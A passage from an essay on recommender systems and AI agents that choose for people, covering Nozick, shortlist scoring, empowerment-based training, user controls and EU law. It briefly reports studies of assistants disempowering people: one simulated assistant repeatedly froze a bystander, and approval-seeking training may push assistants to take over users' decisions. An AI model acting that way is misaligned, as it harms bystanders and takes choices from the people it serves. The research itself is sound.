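Nozick's view that people give their lives meaning by following an overall plan is a reason to think something of value has been lost. As the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) points out, he uses this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to explain why people have rights, especially the right not to be used as tools. His argument is therefore mainly about what others may do to a person without her consent, and it doesn't directly address which choices she may hand over. Teaching notes from Pomona College call his case suggestive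 but thin even as an argument about rights.

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the feelings that go with it. A recommender is quite different from this machine, because people really do watch the films it suggests.

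But Nozick also mentions a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result a person would have produced herself. An agent that books exactly the holiday she would have booked is a small version of it. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. In 1989, he added that people want to really choose, and choose freely, rather than merely seem to.

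The New Statesman (2025) suggests that our reluctance to enter the experience machine may be mere status quo bias, a preference for whatever we already have. The same bias could explain our reluctance to delegate choices to AI agents. Someone who had relied on an agent since childhood might be just as reluctant to start booking her own holidays, and we would hardly conclude from her reluctance that choosing is bad for people. Our reluctance to delegate is therefore weak evidence that choosing has intrinsic value.

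Nozick's view also allows a good deal of delegation. He says that using the experience machine for a while might be fine, and that he objects to spending one's whole life on it. An overall plan doesn't have to include every detail. If a woman decides to spend her evenings with her children and lets an agent pick the films, she is still following her own plan. The objection is much more serious when a system picks her career or her partner. But small choices add up, and after twenty years of letting a system decide what she reads, hears and watches, she may have interests that were never part of any plan she made.

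Sometimes the system can't deliver the same result, because part of the result is that a particular person chose it. A book for her birthday means more to a woman if her brother thought about what she would like and chose it himself than if his agent picked and sent the same book.

### What would remain in dispute if recommenders were perfect?

Imagine a recommender that knows what the viewer would want on reflection, explains its suggestions and lets her overrule it at any time, without weakening her judgement or wasting her evenings. Brown would have little to complain about, and neither would Nitzberg and colleagues, because their objections concern what today's systems do. Sugden would have no objection either, since every film would still be available to the viewer.

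Somebody who agreed with Nozick could still object if the viewer let the system make the decisions that shape her life. Somebody who cared only about results would think this objection confused. Experiments can't settle which view is right, but they can show how many people would pay to keep a choice and how many would pay to get rid of it. Both groups are large, so the no-loss argument may be right about the viewer and wrong about her flatmate, even if they use the same system and it always picks the right film for both of them.

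## How can a system help people choose without choosing for them?

A recommender can save a viewer most of the search and still leave the choice to her by showing a few films that together cover what she might want. A service that scores each film separately can miss the best shortlist. For example, it might show her a comedy and a thriller when a comedy and a documentary would be worth more to her as a pair (10 instead of 9.2).

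### Scoring the whole list

The service can instead score a shortlist as a whole, as Arrow valued a menu. For each mood she might be in, it multiplies the value of the best film on the list for that mood by the chance of that mood. It then adds up the results to get the list's score, V. A "mood" can stand for anything the service doesn't know about her. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses the same kind of score, called "expected utility of selection", to build sets of suggestions for people to pick from.

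Designers of recommenders often treat accuracy and variety as rival goals. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) argues that the two conflict because standard measures of accuracy ignore how few of the recommended items people consume. If the viewer were going to watch both films on her list, the comedy and the thriller would be the best pair, with a total of 14.8 against 14.4. But she will watch only one, so a second film that suits the same mood adds little. In the paper's simplified model, accounting for this produces a varied list without a separate reward for variety.

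Comparing every possible list is impractical, since a catalogue of 7,000 titles has more than 10³¹ lists of ten. The usual shortcut is a greedy method, which starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever film raises V the most. For our viewer, it picks the comedy first and then the documentary, because once the comedy is on the list, the documentary raises V more than the thriller would.

The greedy method can miss the best list. Suppose two moods are equally likely. Film A is worth 6 in either mood, film B is worth 10 in the first mood and nothing in the second, and film C is worth nothing in the first and 10 in the second. The method picks A first, because A is worth 6 on average and the others are worth 5. It then adds B or C, which makes a pair worth 8 on average, while B and C together are worth 10.

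The greedy method can fall only so far short of the best list, though, because a film never adds more to a long list than to a part of that list. Let V* be the value of the best list of k films. Adding all k of them to the current list would close the gap to V*, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it, and the film the greedy method picks does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V*, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. The greedy list is therefore worth at least 63 percent of the best one. This guarantee depends on how accurately the service estimates the likelihood of each mood and the value of each film in that mood.

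*Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (Sarmasarkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on MovieLens film ratings. To protect privacy, the user's device adds noise to her data before sending it. The server finds users who resemble the noisy profile and greedily builds a list with something good for each of them. The device, which has the true data, then picks the best film on the list. This achieved about 97 percent of the best possible value, compared with 91 percent when the server returned a single film. A neural network's predictions stood in for people's real tastes, and the software made the final pick, so the experiment did not test whether people enjoy choosing from such lists. But it does show how much a few well-chosen options can make up for the server's noisy data.

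### One answer, several, or a question

An assistant can also ask people which option they prefer. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that, under very general assumptions, the best shortlist is also the best set of options to ask about. If the service doesn't know the viewer's mood, it should play the comedy, which is worth 8. If it first asks whether she would prefer the comedy or the documentary, her answer reveals her mood, and she gets a film worth 10.

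Other questions may work just as well. "The comedy or the thriller?" is a poor shortlist, but if she answers "the thriller", the service can work out that she is alert and offer her the documentary instead.

Answering questions takes time and mental effort, so *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* recommends asking only questions with a high expected value. The same applies to shortlists, because comparing films takes effort too. If the service reads the viewer's mood correctly 98 percent of the time, playing its own pick loses her only 0.11 on average, so a shortlist isn't worthwhile even if comparing the options takes just 0.3 of effort. With twenty times as much at stake and the same accuracy, the service's pick would lose her 2.24 on average, so she should compare the options herself unless that takes more than seven times as much effort.

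A single answer suits a routine request like reordering printer paper. A few options with reasons are better when the choice depends on something only the user can weigh. If someone asks an agent for a reliable work laptop, it could show a cheap one and a light one, and say how much more the lighter one costs. Asking a question first makes most sense when no short list could cover the possibilities, as when someone wants a holiday and hasn't said whether her children are coming. Questions work less well for films, since viewers often can't say what they want.

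All this assumes that the person wants a good result with little effort, but a student may want to work the answer out. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, includes requests in which the user wants guidance on a topic, such as overfitting in statistics, and asks the assistant not to state the answer directly. An assistant scores well if it explains what the student needs to know without giving away the solution. This takes the student longer and would irritate somebody who just needed the answer.

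Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about a decision, but should then go along with it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec take much the same position. They also tell the model to ask when a request is seriously unclear and to settle minor ambiguities itself. Anthropic wrote more about people's dependence on the assistant, which it accepts where the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

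*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. A developer who trains a model to win immediate approval may therefore be training it to take over decisions, even if the developer's stated aim is to leave them to users. The ratings don't show that these users lost any control, but they are a reason not to treat approval as evidence that an assistant supports people's choices.

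### Rewarding an assistant for keeping options open

Shortlists require a system to guess what a person might want. Some AI researchers have tried to avoid this by rewarding an assistant for how much influence the person has over what happens next, which they call her empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

E = the highest possible value of I(A; S′), over all the ways she could choose her actions A,

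where S′ is the situation that results. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the two: how much knowing her action tells an observer about the result, measured in bits.

If each action reliably leads to a different result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results. A viewer who can play any of three films has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a viewer with one film has 0. This ranks menus exactly as the counting rule does, so it also ignores how good or similar the films are. Unlike a count, empowerment depends on whether her actions work. With two films she has 1 bit, but if an agent plays the wrong one a tenth of the time, she has only about 0.53.

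The maximum is hard to compute, so recent experiments use "effective empowerment", the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. It is 0.97 bits for someone who picks the comedy on 60 percent of evenings and the documentary on the rest, and zero for someone who picks the comedy every evening, no matter how many other films she could have played.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Writing predictable code gives her little influence over the program, so they trained the assistant to write that part and stop where her next step could go several ways. To do this, they took existing programs and used a language model to find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text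 have probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three multiply to 0.81, and the fourth would bring the product down to 0.24, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, without knowing which was which.

| | Empowering assistant | Untrained assistant |
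|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. People accepted fewer suggestions in total from the empowering assistant, about 17 per person compared with 21, so they probably liked it for interrupting less. The study can't separate the effect of stopping at decision points from the effect of writing less. In simulations with a language model as the programmer, though, the method also beat assistants trained to write passages of fixed or random length. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which are more uniform than most real code.

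The method also treats a predictable choice as one the person doesn't need to make. That is reasonable for routine code, but Rima's decision to go out was predictable too, and it mattered that she made it herself. An unpredictable choice can also be unimportant. Programmers name their variables differently, for example, and it seldom makes much difference.

Helping one person control what happens can leave someone else with less control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander moving around a small grid with walls and boxes. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each. When the assistant maximised its user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant. When it inferred the user's goal and pursued that instead, the bystander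 lost empowerment in 49 to 96 percent. The 96 percent figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander and did so repeatedly when he moved near the user.

Yang and colleagues measured these losses against an assistant that moved at random, which makes some of them look worse than they are. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left him there, but random moves might have freed him by accident. Still, the problem is realistic. Their example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that her team can't find one.

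Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where he had been losing out, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this approach to whole populations, with an objective that combines people's power fairly across individuals and over time, though someone still has to decide what counts as fair.

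### Controls, explanations and pairs

Designers can also give people ways to steer a recommender without changing its objective. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a mock-up of a TikTok-style feed with such controls and showed it to 19 people. Users could set how much their searches, clicks or friends' activity counted, and whether recent behaviour should outweigh old habits. An "Adventure" slider mixed in random videos, and labels showed which data each recommendation was based on. Users could also save their settings as modes, such as one for work and one for relaxing.

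On a five-point scale, participants rated their control over the recommenders they normally used at 2.77 and their control over the mock-up at 4.51. They rated transparency at 2.95 and 4.63. The participants were a small group, mostly students, giving their first impressions of a design that couldn't alter their real feeds. Their ratings show that people like the idea of such controls, but not that the controls would lead to better choices or that people would keep using them. Few participants had explored the settings on the services they already used.

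The controls also had drawbacks. Some participants found them complicated, and many preferred ready-made modes to setting up their own. Seeing how much data the system used made some of them uneasy, though they still wanted to know. One called explanations an "illusion of control" if users couldn't change anything. Another noticed that with so many settings to adjust, she thought less about whether the company was selling her data.

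Showing options two at a time might reduce the effort of choosing without removing any of them. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* argues for this with a mathematical model but no experiment. In its example, a customer prefers coffee to juice and juice to tea, but may overlook some of the drinks. Given the assumed chances of noticing each drink, she picks coffee 60 percent of the time when shown all three at once. If she first compares coffee with tea and then the winner with juice, coffee wins each round 90 percent of the time, so it wins both 81 percent of the time.

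The result depends on her paying more attention to pairs. If she notices each drink with the same probability in either format, pairs do worse, because she has more comparisons to get right. Long lists are also a problem. With ten drinks, coffee would have to win nine rounds if it came first, but only one if it came last. At 90 percent per round, it would win all nine only 39 percent of the time. So whoever sets the order could influence the result, much as with a ranked list.

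### Could a questionnaire measure autonomy?

A service that wanted to know whether such measures worked would need to measure something other than clicks. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, proposes borrowing a questionnaire from self-determination theory, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It has three scales:

- Self-congruence is how far a person's actions fit her values.
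- Interest-taking is how curious she is about her own experiences and reactions.
- Low susceptibility to control is how well she resists pressure from others.

The index measures a trait of an individual, so Varshney suggests averaging it over a system's users to assess the system, as other researchers have done with technology for older people. Designers could then train recommenders to raise the average. His paper is a proposal without data, and he leaves open whether anyone could measure respect for autonomy mathematically, without testing people.

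One service might score higher than another because more independent people use it, so researchers would have to assign people to systems at random. A trait may also change too slowly to show the effect of a new design within a few weeks. The harder problem is that people judge their own independence poorly. In *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani cite evidence that even people who know about online algorithms stay confident in their autonomy and don't allow for how they might be influenced. A recommender trained to raise the score might only learn to make people feel free, as the signs in the basketball shop did. It would be safer to use the questionnaire alongside a check on what people can actually find and choose.

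### When the system learns from the change

Anything that changes what people see also changes the data a recommender learns from. In the campaign urging users to go to bed, the short-video platform raised the score of the celebrity reminders only until one appeared in a user's feed. Each user therefore got at most one boosted video, on a service that shows the average person about 400 a day. But Luo and colleagues found that eight weeks after the campaign, these users' late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher than the control group's. Over those weeks, the share of game videos in their feeds was 3.9 percent higher than in the control group's, and the share of book videos was 2.4 percent lower.

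The platform had assigned users at random, and people who never opened the app at night showed no change, so the campaign almost certainly caused the increase. The changes in the feeds suggest that the recommender learned from the campaign, but they don't show it directly. Luo and colleagues see the result partly as an improvement because the system found something people wanted, which is a generous interpretation given that the campaign was about sleep.

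A control like the Adventure slider could backfire in the same way. If a viewer asks for an hour of random videos and watches one about poker to the end, the recommender may show her poker for weeks. Some of Wu and colleagues' participants foresaw this and wanted to decide whether the system kept the data from each mode. Discarding the data would prevent the problem, but the system would learn nothing from her exploring, even if she found something she loved. Either way, a service should track the effects of such a control for months before calling it a success.

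### What EU law requires

Much of this is optional for companies, but the EU requires a few measures. Before the rules took effect, Djeffal and colleagues argued that regulators should protect autonomy through the design of recommenders, people's rights over their data, and transparency. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, includes some measures of each kind.

Article 27 applies to online platforms other than small businesses. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria its recommender uses and why some count more than others. It must also describe any options users have to change them. If it offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the site where the ranking appears.

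Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. A feed in date order would qualify, as would one that showed everyone the most popular posts. The company can still make the profiled feed the default.

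A choice is worth little if it is hard to find or doesn't last. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but switched back to the profiled one when a user reopened the app or moved to another section. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, also used the law in June 2025 to make binding a set of commitments by the online marketplace AliExpress, some of which concerned the transparency of its recommender.

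The two articles let people opt out of personalisation, but they don't require the alternative to be good. A feed of the most popular posts would probably have the drawbacks that Zielnicki and colleagues estimated for showing every Netflix user the same hits. (These rules generally don't cover Netflix itself, because it streams a licensed catalogue and doesn't host users' posts.) Someone who switches off profiling may therefore get a feed that suits her less well and is more like everybody else's. She would have more control if she could keep the personalisation and tell the system what to base it on, which the law allows but doesn't require.
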